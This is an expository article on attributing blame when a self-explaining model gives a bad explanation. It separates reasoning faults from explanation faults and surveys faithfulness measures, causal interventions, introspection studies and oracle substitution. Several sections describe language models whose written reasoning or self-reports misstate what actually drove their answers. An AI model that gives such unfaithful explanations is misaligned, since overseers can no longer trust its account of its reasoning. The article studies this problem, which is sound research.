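# Attributing blame when a self-explaining model gives a bad explanation

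## Models that give both a decision and an explanation

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that outputs both a decision and an explanation of that decision. The decision may be a diagnosis, a label for a text or the answer to a question. The explanation may be a set of scores, a few words from the input, or ordinary prose. An odd explanation may accurately describe bad reasoning or misdescribe good reasoning, and these faults need different repairs. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes both faults and notes that they can occur together. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists a similar task, assigning blame to a component, among the purposes of human explanations.

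One question in *NeuroFaith* (2025), by Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, is which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. Answering it takes two facts, that Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona* and that Bergman was Swedish. Suppose a language model answers "Sweden" and explains that Victor Sjöström directed the film. The answer is right, but the explanation is wrong because it names a different Swedish director.

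At least three processes could have produced this output. The model may have retrieved Sjöström, then his country, and been right by luck. It may have retrieved Bergman, derived Sweden from him, and then written the wrong name. Or it may have gone straight from *Persona* to Sweden without retrieving a director, and made up the middle step afterwards. The output is the same in all three cases, but Bhan and colleagues found signs of each pattern when they decoded models' hidden states, the vectors of numbers a network computes at each layer and position.

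In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and tested whether the description increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names. They found strong evidence that it did. The evidence that models then used the recalled name for the second step was only moderate on average, although for certain types of relation the two-step route appeared in more than 80% of prompts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) used a harder test that excluded shortcuts, which are ways to reach the answer without the reasoning the task is meant to require. Two leading models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored only 8.4% and 7.6% at combining two facts without writing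 out the middle one. Both scored above 80% when the middle fact was a country and below 7% when it was a year. So a model can hold Bergman internally without having written his name, but it would be rash to assume that it does.

A *reasoning fault* is an error in the computation that produced the decision. An *explanation fault* is an error in the step from that computation to the explanation, so that the explanation misreports the computation. The model that retrieved Sjöström and got the right answer by luck has only a reasoning fault. The model that retrieved Bergman but wrote "Sjöström" has only an explanation fault. The shortcut model has an explanation fault because it reports a step it never took. Whether it also has a reasoning fault depends on the task. A direct link from film to country gives the right answer for *Persona*, but it would give the wrong one for *The Sacrifice*, a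 Swedish film whose director, Andrei Tarkovsky, came from the Soviet Union. If the task requires the model to use the director, the shortcut is a reasoning fault even though the answer for *Persona* is correct.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what drove the decision, whether or not that was good reasoning. It is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to a person. It is *correct* if its content is true of the world or of the task, whether or not the model used it. Much of the later literature takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticizes many authors for conflating faithfulness with plausibility.

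A faithful explanation can be absurd. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a classifier that separated documents on Christianity from documents on atheism with 94% accuracy, using words in the headers such as "Posting" and "Host". If the classifier had explained a decision with "because the header contains 'Posting'", it would have given its real reason, but no reader would have found that reason sensible.

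Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. Testing whether people do better with explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides.

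An explanation can just as easily be correct without being faithful. If the shortcut model goes straight from *Persona* to Sweden and then writes that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, its statement is true but its explanation is unfaithful, because Bergman played no part in the answer. Bhan and colleagues call this an "explainer parrot". The lucky model does the reverse, making a false statement about the film that accurately reports its computation.

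The word "faithful" needs care for two reasons. First, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation approximates the computation and so loses some of it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats explanations as simplified and possibly imprecise. A yes-or-no verdict does little harm in the *Persona* case, where everything depends on one name, but it may do a lot of harm when applied to a page of reasoning. Second, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that writers on hallucination often use "faithful" for a different property, that of output sticking to the user's input.

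### How such models are built

*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) traces models that explain their own decisions to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built networks whose explanations are part of the calculation, described in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. The same year, Camburu and colleagues published human-written explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences and trained networks to produce similar ones. Studies of that period often call an explanation a *rationale*, meaning either words selected from the input or free text. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a separate model typically wrote the free-text kind. Today's language models write their own explanations, before or after answering.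 All of these differ from post-hoc methods, which *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) defines as methods that perform additional operations after a model has made its prediction.

Some self-explaining models, but not all, have one part that decides and another that explains. Elton describes two networks that classify nodules in lung scans. Clinicians had labelled each nodule as cancerous or not and scored it from 1 to 5 on visual attributes such as sphericity and lobulation. The networks share their early layers and then divide into branches, one for the diagnosis and the rest for the attribute scores, which serve as the explanation. A reasoning fault can occur in the shared layers or in the diagnostic branch. An explanation fault can occur in an attribute branch, but it can also arise when every branch is accurate, if the diagnosis rests on something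 other than the listed attributes. Elton objects that nobody had shown that the diagnosis does rest on them. An error in the shared layers, such as a poorly detected edge, may affect both the diagnosis and the scores.

Text systems have used a similar layout. Camburu and colleagues worked on natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their PredictAndExplain network encodes the two sentences as a vector, and a classifier picks the label from that vector. A second component, a decoder, receives the same vector plus the chosen label and writes an explanation. This is a *joint model*, one network trained to produce decision and explanation together, and its training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

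total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss,

with α set to 0.6. Adding the decoder left label accuracy almost untouched, at 83.96% against 84.01% without it. Yet among the first 100 test pairs the network labelled 80 correctly, and for those 80 only 34.68% of the explanations were correct. That is the *Persona* puzzle some fifty times over. The decoder never sees the inner workings of the classifier, so it could learn what a good explanation of "contradiction" looks like without any information on why the classifier chose that label. In work on images and text, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) calls a task module followed by an explanation module the standard configuration.

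A *pipeline* runs separate components in sequence, typically one that writes a rationale and one that decides from it. Pipelines are attractive because the deciding component sees only the rationale, so whatever it uses must be there. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) therefore describes them as faithful by construction, "with caveats". If a pipeline given the *Persona* question writes "Sjöström directed *Persona*, and Sjöström was Swedish" and then answers Sweden from that rationale, the answer was based on the false sentence, so what looks like a bad explanation is a reasoning fault.

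The caveats concern both the writer and the decider. A rationale has to support some answer, so the writer must first implicitly choose one, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note. It could therefore reach Sweden by a shortcut and then compose a sentence to fit, which puts an explanation fault inside the writer. The decider might respond to phrasing more than to content. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the explanations alone, without the two sentences each one was about, and it recovered the right label 96.83% of the time. They reasonably took this as support for the pipeline design. But they had also noticed annotators falling back on templates such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for one particular label, and had the explanations that matched a template rewritten. A decider can exploit any such wording patterns that remain.

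Pipelines also lose information. In one example from the tests of Wiegreffe and colleagues, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The decider sees the options and the rationale, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", but not the question. Letting it see the question as well raised accuracy from 84.84% to 90.42% on one version of this commonsense dataset and from 68.63% to 80.84% on another, even with rationales written by people. But a decider that sees the question can ignore the rationale, so the pipeline no longer guarantees that the decision depends on it.

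Concept-based networks try to close the gap by computing the decision from the explanation's own numbers. In the design of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, an encoder turns the input x into a few concept values h₁(x), …, hₖ(x), each giving the degree to which some feature is present. Another network assigns each concept a relevance score θᵢ(x), and a function g combines the products:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)).

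In the simplest version, g adds them up. The explanation is the list of concept values with their scores. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, and it counted strongly in favour of the predicted digit in both examples shown.

This design has no separate module that could misreport the numbers. A reasoning fault would be in the encoder, which may detect a stroke that is not there, or in the scores. Explanation faults have fewer places to occur, but they are still possible. Someone has to interpret each learned concept using only the training examples that activate it most, a step that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede is "more subjective". If a concept labelled "diagonal strokes" also responds to thick ink, the label is inaccurate. The scores should also show how the output would change if each concept changed, but the training penalty encourages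 this without guaranteeing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists concept-based designs as one of five families of networks with built-in explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until someone has tested it, and this applies to all five families.

Joint text models use no special architecture. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a general text model to follow its answer with a reason. Given a film review with "explain sentiment:" in front, it learns to output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The same layers and weights produce both the decision and the explanation, so there is no separate explanation module. Only the order separates the two, so a reasoning fault occurs in the computation that ends in the word "negative", and an explanation fault occurs in what comes after.

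Training of this kind rewards a model for writing explanations like those of human annotators, who knew nothing about the model's computation. At best, this teaches the model to sound plausible, and some human explanations can hardly teach even that. In one dataset, the explanation for why "printer" is the answer to "What do you fill with ink to print?" is "health complications". Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation", and Wiegreffe and colleagues add that a large enough network might learn to label and explain equally well without relying on shared information for the two tasks.

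Present-day language models can do the same without task-specific explanations. Under *predict-then-explain*, as in the *Persona* example, the model answers first and explains afterwards. When it writes "Sjöström", the word "Sweden" is already in the text it is continuing, so any Swedish director would make the passage coherent. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such explanations come from the same process as the answers, with no additional information about how that process ran, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. An explanation fault in these models is therefore a mismatch between the model's computation and the text of its explanation, and there may be no faulty component to find.

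Under *explain-then-predict*, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, as in chain-of-thought prompting. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for systems that decide from the explanation alone, which excludes chain of thought. The difference affects how to attribute blame. Suppose a language model wrongly writes that Sjöström directed *Persona*, then that he was Swedish, and then answers "Sweden". The answer may well have come from the written name, and in that case the mistake is a reasoning fault. But the model can still use the question, unlike the deciding model in a pipeline, which receives only the explanation. It could get "Sweden" straight from the film's title, and its written steps would then misreport the computation even though they came first.

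## Why the two outputs do not show which part failed

In most of these designs, the decision and the explanation come from the same hidden computation. In a causal graph, an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first can change the second. Here, one arrow runs from the input to the hidden computation, and two more run from there, one to the decision and one to the explanation. Under predict-then-explain, there may also be an arrow directly from the decision to the explanation.

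In the *Persona* example, the name "Sjöström" could have reached the explanation from the hidden computation or from the written answer "Sweden". A reasoning fault lies in the hidden computation or between it and the decision, while an explanation fault lies on a route into the explanation. The reader sees the input and the two outputs, but not the routes between them.

Under explain-then-predict, the arrow between the outputs runs from the written reasoning to the answer, but it may be missing. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for it with *interventions*, which change one part of a system to see what else changes. They kept the question fixed and altered either the written reasoning or the instructions around the question. If only changes to the reasoning affect the answer, the graph is a chain from instructions to reasoning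 to answer. If only changes to the instructions affect it, the instructions are a common cause of both outputs, and the answer does not depend on the written reasoning. The answer may also respond to both kinds of change, or to neither. Bao and colleagues warn that the common-cause pattern is hard to spot in a response until the reasoning and the answer visibly contradict each other.

The follow-up *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in a single model, GPT-4. On addition, random content in the written steps lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, whereas suggesting a wrong answer in the instructions lowered it to 82.6%. On multiplication, random content lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, and the suggestion did no harm. So a model's answers can depend heavily on its written steps in one arithmetic task and hardly at all in a similar one. However,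 the paper's labels are based on tests of statistical significance and can overstate how much the answer depends on the steps. The paper classes GPT-4 as a chain on the logic dataset ProofWriter, where random content lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 62.6%.

### Four combinations, and the reader

A model's reasoning can be sound or faulty, and its explanation of that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful. In each of the four combinations below, the model answers "Sweden".

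| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Retrieves Bergman, writes "Bergman": no fault | Retrieves Bergman, writes "Sjöström": explanation fault |
| Faulty reasoning | Retrieves Sjöström, writes "Sjöström": reasoning fault | Takes the shortcut and writes "Sjöström", or retrieves Sjöström and writes "Bergman": both faults |

Three of the four cells can produce the same odd output, "Sweden" with Sjöström as the reason. The model that retrieves Sjöström but writes "Bergman" is more worrying, because its two errors leave the reader with a right answer, a correct explanation and no reason to investigate. The model still retrieved the wrong director, and a different question could expose that error. If asked when the director of *Persona* died, the same model might answer 1960, the year Sjöström died, instead of 2007.

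Readers can object even when both the reasoning and the explanation are sound, because the reasoning may be unfamiliar. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes in *a geometric calculator* how the language model Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model turns August into the number 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back into February. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. If a model faithfully explained a sum by describing a helix, the explanation would sound like nonsense to a reader who expected it to carry the one, but the reader's expectation would be what needed correcting.

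*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) divides explanation failures into those of the system and those of the user. A system's explanations may be *misleading*, because the model predicts wrongly or the explanation is unfaithful. They may also be *contradictory*, when parts of one explanation conflict, similar cases get dissimilar explanations, or two explanation methods disagree. On the user's side, a *mismatch* occurs when the form of the explanation does not answer the user's question, and an explanation is *counterintuitive* when its content clashes with what an expert already knows. Users may also make *biased inferences*, misreading an explanation because of cognitive biases such as finding longer explanations more plausible.

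The typology's "misleading" class is too coarse for attributing blame, because it combines failures of the model with failures of the explanation. The typology can also put the blame in the wrong place, because it treats the model as working whenever the prediction is accurate. The lucky model that retrieves Sjöström and reports him therefore has no failure on the system's side. If a film historian objected, the explanation would be classed as counterintuitive, a user-specific failure, although the historian would be right. Bove and colleagues do allow that counterintuitive explanations can help people find and fix problems in a system. They also recognise that unstable explanations are ambiguous, since they may come from a defective explanation method or from a model whose behaviour really changes abruptly between similar inputs.

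### How blame depends on an unknown rate

An invented example shows how much the verdict depends on things the reader cannot see. Suppose a model's reasoning is faulty in 20% of cases and its explanation is, independently, unfaithful in 30%. A faithful explanation looks bad exactly when the reasoning is faulty, while an unfaithful one looks bad 40% of the time. The decision is correct in 95% of cases with sound reasoning and 30% of cases with faulty reasoning, regardless of how the explanation looks. A thousand cases then divide as follows.

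| | All cases | Explanation looks bad | Looks bad, decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 560 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning fault only | 140 | 140 | 42 |
| Explanation fault only | 240 | 96 | 91.2 |
| Both faults | 60 | 24 | 7.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 140.4 |

If we know only that the explanation is bad, there is a 140/260, or 54%, chance that the reasoning alone is at fault, a 37% chance that the explanation alone is, and a 9% chance that both are. An engineer who had to guess would start with the reasoning. If the decision turns out to be correct, the three figures become 30%, 65% and 5%, because faulty reasoning seldom leads to correct decisions. The engineer should then start with the explanation. The table also contains 36 cases in which both parts fail but nobody would investigate, because the explanation looks fine.

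If the explanation is unfaithful in only 10% of cases, and the decision is again unknown, the figures are 82%, 15% and 4% after rounding. The engineer has the same bad explanation as before but should now be fairly confident that the reasoning is at fault. Only the rate of unfaithfulness has changed, and nobody has observed that rate.

Collecting more outputs of the same kind does not reveal that rate. Let r be the rate of faulty reasoning, u the rate of unfaithfulness, and s the share of unfaithful explanations that look bad. Then

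share of explanations that look bad = r(1 − u) + us.

The engineer can measure the left side, which is 26% in the first example, but the right side has three unknowns. Setting r to 5%, u to 30% and s to 75% also gives 26%. In that system, the explanation alone would be to blame for 82% of the bad explanations.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when no perfect test for a disease exists. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that one test on one population yields a single number, the share of positives, from which to determine three unknowns: the true prevalence and the test's two error rates. In their example, about 1% of the cattle in a herd have tuberculosis. Even with a blood test that has a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%, four out of five positive results in that herd would be false.

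More tests or more populations can supply the missing information. Two tests on two populations with different prevalences give six independent counts, enough for the six unknowns. For a self-explaining model, the correctness of the decision might serve as the second test, and an easy and a hard set of questions as the two populations. But the method assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true state. This is doubtful when the model writes its explanation to follow its answer, since a wrong answer may itself produce a bad explanation. Lewis and Torgerson also stress that a test's accuracy in one population does not automatically carry over to another. A rate of unfaithfulness measured on film trivia may therefore not hold for medical questions.

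The engineer can't look the rate up either. As Sun notes, the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness that make different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure tests whether the highlighted words are enough to support the prediction, and another tests whether the prediction depends on them. If a film review calls the acting terrible twice, an explanation that highlights one occurrence may pass the first test and fail the second.

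A different proxy in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as highly misleading when it causes every predictor model to wrongly predict the explained model's behaviour. This is a useful measure of harm, but it misses unfaithful explanations that mislead only some of the predictors. Conversely, the paper attributes some of the unfaithfulness it measures to explained models that answer the same question inconsistently, which no explanation could prevent.

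The example also assumed that the two faults occur independently. *RFEval* (2026) offers some support for this. The benchmark gives models reasoning in favour of a wrong answer, and a model that follows it is "faithfully wrong". Across combinations of model and task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 after allowing for differences between models and between tasks, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. But a result about averages does not show that the faults are independent in individual answers, and accuracy is only a rough measure of sound reasoning. If hard questions cause both faults, the example understates how often both parts are to blame.

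### The same problem in attribution methods

The same problem arose before self-explaining language models, with attribution methods, which take a trained network and assign each part of an input, such as a pixel, a share of the credit for the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write that it is hard to "tease apart" errors of the model from errors of the attribution method. They later add a third possible source of error, artefacts of altering the data, and say that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish these artefacts from "a misbehaving model, and a misbehaving attribution method".

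A third possibility is that the test of the explanation is at fault. In one common test, the experimenter alters the pixels with the most credit and measures how far the network's score falls. The score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything the network saw in training, so a large fall does not by itself show that the attribution is right. Another test checks whether the credit lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Credit outside the box may be an error of the method, or the network may have used the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

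Sundararajan and colleagues therefore turned from experiments to axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature receives some credit. Explaining a prediction by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input, breaks this rule. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is the only input. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the path from a baseline, here x = 0, to the input and gives x a credit of 1, the full change in the output.

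This establishes with certainty that the explanation is at fault, because the function is simple enough to know completely. The axioms help less with a single odd explanation from a large network. One of them, implementation invariance, even rules out the distinction at issue in the *Persona* case, because it requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. If a network that uses the director and one that takes the shortcut always gave the same output, they would have to receive the same explanation. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, repeat the objection to empirical tests and add that it is difficult to define what to expect of an attribution method.

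Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, designed an experiment that isolates errors in the explanation method. They put four photographs in a grid and rewired an image classifier so that each output was connected to only one photograph. If a method explaining that output credits any of the other three photographs, the error must be the method's, whatever the quality of the classifier. They also placed two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight features typical of the class whether or not the network used them. Some methods did credit disconnected photographs. The experiment cannot show that credit within the connected photograph is right.

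### Interventions that would identify each fault

An intervention can separate the faults in a self-explaining model, too, if it acts on one arrow at a time. Establishing a reasoning fault requires showing that the decision depended on an intermediate step and that the step was wrong. In the *Persona* case, the experimenter might start with *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They would run the model on *The Sacrifice*, Tarkovsky's Swedish film, and copy the hidden states from the stage where the director should be represented into the run on *Persona*. If the answer changes to the Soviet Union, the decision depends on the director. If it remains Sweden, the copied states may carry only the film's country. A *probe*, which reads a piece of information out of hidden states, could then show which director was represented in the original *Persona*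 run. If it was Sjöström, the reasoning was faulty. If it was Bergman, the reasoning was sound and the written "Sjöström" is an explanation fault.

An experimenter can also establish an explanation fault by showing that the cited reason played no part in the answer. If the experimenter removes the information about Sjöström from the hidden states (an *ablation*) and the answer is still Sweden, the model was probably not relying on that information, though it might have had a backup route to the answer. To test the arrow from the decision to the explanation, the experimenter would leave the hidden computation that led to the answer unchanged and replace the written "Sweden" with "Denmark". If the model then names a Danish director just as confidently, its explanation is following the written answer.

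*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) turns these two arrows into criteria for a model's reports about itself. A report is *grounded* if a different internal state would have led to a different report. It has *internality* if this influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output. In one experiment, Lindsey put the unsuitable word "bread" into a Claude model's reply, and the model reported that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected a representation of bread into the hidden states before that word, the model reported that the word was intended. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the hidden states. The effect was unreliable, and it concerns whether a word was intended, which is much simpler than why a model reached a decision.

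Finding a fault in one part does not show that the other part worked, so concluding that both failed requires testing each part separately on the same case. In a pipeline, the experimenter can replace a whole component with a correct one, but the blame each component gets may then depend on which one is replaced first. Reading more explanations is no substitute for these tests because, as Eftekharizadeh argues in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cause may have influenced an explanation without being named in it.

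### One network with shared weights

These tests seem to presuppose that one part decides and another explains, but a language model uses the same weights for both. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) holds that the capacity to explain is not a separate faculty. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that evidence of models explaining their own internal states better than other models can does not imply a distinct process of self-examination. The advantage follows from the architecture, because a model works in its own system of representations. If no separate module produces the explanations, there seems to be no module to blame for a bad one.

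The objection is right that the model has no separate modules for answering and explaining, but it can still be possible to locate a fault. In predict-then-explain, the model writes its answer before its explanation. Nothing that happens after the answer is written can have caused it, so a mistake that first arises then is an explanation fault, even if the same weights produce both outputs. Researchers can also test whether the two outputs depend on the same hidden states.

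Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. They trained one version with a penalty that kept its answers close to the original model's, and another without it. They then copied hidden states between pairs of prompts, at one layer and one word position at a time, and measured how far each copied state shifted the answer and the explanation. Across positions, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the version with the penalty and 0.527 in the version without it. Both versions use the same weights to answer and to explain, so sharing weights does not determine how closely explaining and deciding are connected. However, the high correlation does not show that the explanations are right, and these explanations only predict "would change"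 or "would not change", which is far simpler than giving a paragraph of reasons.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show why it matters to test what causes a report as well as whether it is accurate. They trained models to report the activity of one of their own neurons, which the experimenters could measure exactly. On ordinary text, the reports tracked the true values well. But when the experimenters replaced the neuron's value during the run, reports on neurons in late layers tracked the new value no better than chance at any position but the last. The models had learned to infer the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call "causal bypass". Adding replaced values to the training fixed most of this. Success only on replaced values would suggest that a model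 merely detects tampering, so Tang and colleagues require success both with and without replacement.

Two difficulties remain. The first is that training a model to explain itself better may also change how it decides, because the weights are shared. Guo and colleagues added their penalty to limit this drift. The second is that several accounts of a computation may fit equally well, and an explanation may be faithful to one and unfaithful to another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate account of how each one worked. In a network that computes "one or the other but not both" from two inputs, they found several incompatible algorithms that passed the same causal tests perfectly. Nobody knows whether larger networks are as ambiguous, because nobody can list all the candidates for them.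 Testing whether the decision depends on a particular piece of information, such as the name of the director, requires much less than a complete algorithm, so this problem affects it less.

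## Replacing one component with a correct one

When a system has separate parts, an experimenter can look for the faulty one by replacing one part's output with a correct output and running the rest as before. If the final result improves, the experimenter credits the improvement to correcting that part. This is called *oracle substitution*. An oracle is any source of correct outputs, usually a person or a set of human labels.

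*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to a system that captions photographs. The system does not explain itself, but people can read what passes between its three parts. A visual detector lists words for what is in the photograph, each with a confidence score. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns these words into 500 likely captions. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and selects one.

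Crowdworkers judged the captions for 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. Workers then repaired each component's output. For the detector, they corrected the list of words. For the language model, they marked captions that were badly written or made no sense, and the researchers removed these. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. After each repair, the researchers ran the remaining components and had workers judge the new captions.

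| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The designers had wrongly assumed that a better detector would help more than a better reranker. But the repairs were not equally thorough, and the blame a component receives depends partly on what the oracle may change. Workers could only remove captions from the language model's output, so the 1.5 points measure the value of a filter, and a perfect language model may be worth much more. The reranker's repair was also limited, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. Repairing the earlier parts as well put better captions on the list, which is how the fully repaired system could reach 86.9%.

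### Entangled parts and repairs that backfire

The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though it contained no blender. The detector listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word but ranked the sentence 108th out of 500. The reranker then selected this caption despite the word's low score. Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled and conclude that nobody can separate the three contributions to this error.

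Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace the difficulty to a lack of specifications. If a tax program gets the deductions wrong only because it started from the wrong income, the fault lies in the income module, since the deductions module correctly processed the figure it received. A language model has no specification for handling a word that probably does not belong on its list. Oracle substitution partly avoids this question because it measures how much a repair would help without determining what each component should have done.

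Correcting one component's output can also make the final caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear, the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. Removing "computer" from the detector's list and giving full confidence to the words that belonged there, including "glasses", produced a caption about a person in glasses holding the bear. The language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, so it added a person. Across all 1,000 photographs, correcting only the activity words lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

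Kästner and colleagues point out that a later model may learn to compensate for common mistakes in its input. Correcting an earlier component then removes the mistakes but leaves the compensation in place. So even if the correction doesn't improve the final output, or makes it worse, the component may still have been at fault. For example, the detector was wrong about the computer regardless of how correcting it affected the caption.

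### Rationale pipelines

In the rationale pipelines of Wiegreffe and colleagues, the writer and the decider are separately trained copies of T5, a small language model. The researchers tested the decider with the writer's rationales and with human ones, and compared it with a second decider that also saw the question. The results below are for CoS-E v1.0, the dataset with the hamburger question.

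| What the decider receives | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Generated rationale | 53.47% | |
| Human rationale | 84.84% | 31.37 |
| Human rationale and question | 90.42% | 5.58 |

The pipeline falls 46.53 points short of perfect accuracy. On the simplest reading, 31.37 of those points are due to the writer, 5.58 to rationales that leave out something the decider needs, and the remaining 9.58 to the decider.

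The writer's share includes both reasoning faults and explanation faults. Human rationales explain the correct answer, so substituting them supplies both an answer and an explanation. The pipeline's writer was trained without the answers. If it picks the wrong option and writes a rationale for it, the error is a reasoning fault. If it picks the right option but its rationale does not make this clear, the error is an explanation fault. A further test by Wiegreffe and colleagues hints at the proportions. Rationales from a joint model, trained to answer as well as explain, brought the same decider to 62.00%, so training on the answers recovered about a quarter of the writer's gap. On the sentence pairs of Camburu and colleagues, which have far more training examples, the whole gap between generated and human rationales was only 8.56 points.

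The 5.58 points for insufficient rationales come from comparing two different networks, so some of the difference may be due to their training. Wiegreffe and colleagues' figures also imply that a model given only the question scores about 69.2%, nearly 16 points better than the full pipeline. Adding a generated rationale to the question lowers this to about 57.1%. This drop counts against the writer, but it is also good evidence that the decider's answers depend on the rationale, since a rationale without influence could not have lowered the score.

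The last 9.58 points are an upper limit on the decider's share, because some of the human rationales may be useless and some of the dataset's answers may be wrong.

### How the order of repairs changes the blame

When components interact, the gain from repairing each one can depend on the order of the repairs. In an invented example, a system with components A and B has an accuracy of 60%. Repairing only A raises it to 70%, repairing only B raises it to 65%, and repairing both raises it to 90%. If A is repaired first, it adds 10 points and B adds 20. If B is repaired first, it adds 5 points and A adds 25.

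The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a component's contribution over all possible orders:

| Component | Gain if repaired first | Gain if repaired second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |

The averages add up to the full 30 points. Fifteen of those appear only when both components work, and the rule splits them equally. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but an engineer may need a different number. For someone who can make only one repair, the useful comparison is between the 10 points gained by repairing A alone and the 5 gained by repairing B alone. If a colleague is already repairing B, repairing A adds 25 points.

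The rule needs a result for every combination of repairs, and each additional component doubles the number of combinations. Three components have eight, of which Nushi and colleagues report five. The gains from repairing each component alone add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 gained by repairing all three together, so the entanglement that was plain in the blender caption hardly shows in the totals. The pipeline of Wiegreffe and colleagues covers all four combinations of rationale and question. Human rationales add 31.4 points when the decider isn't given the question and 33.4 when it is, so the order of repairs makes little difference here either.

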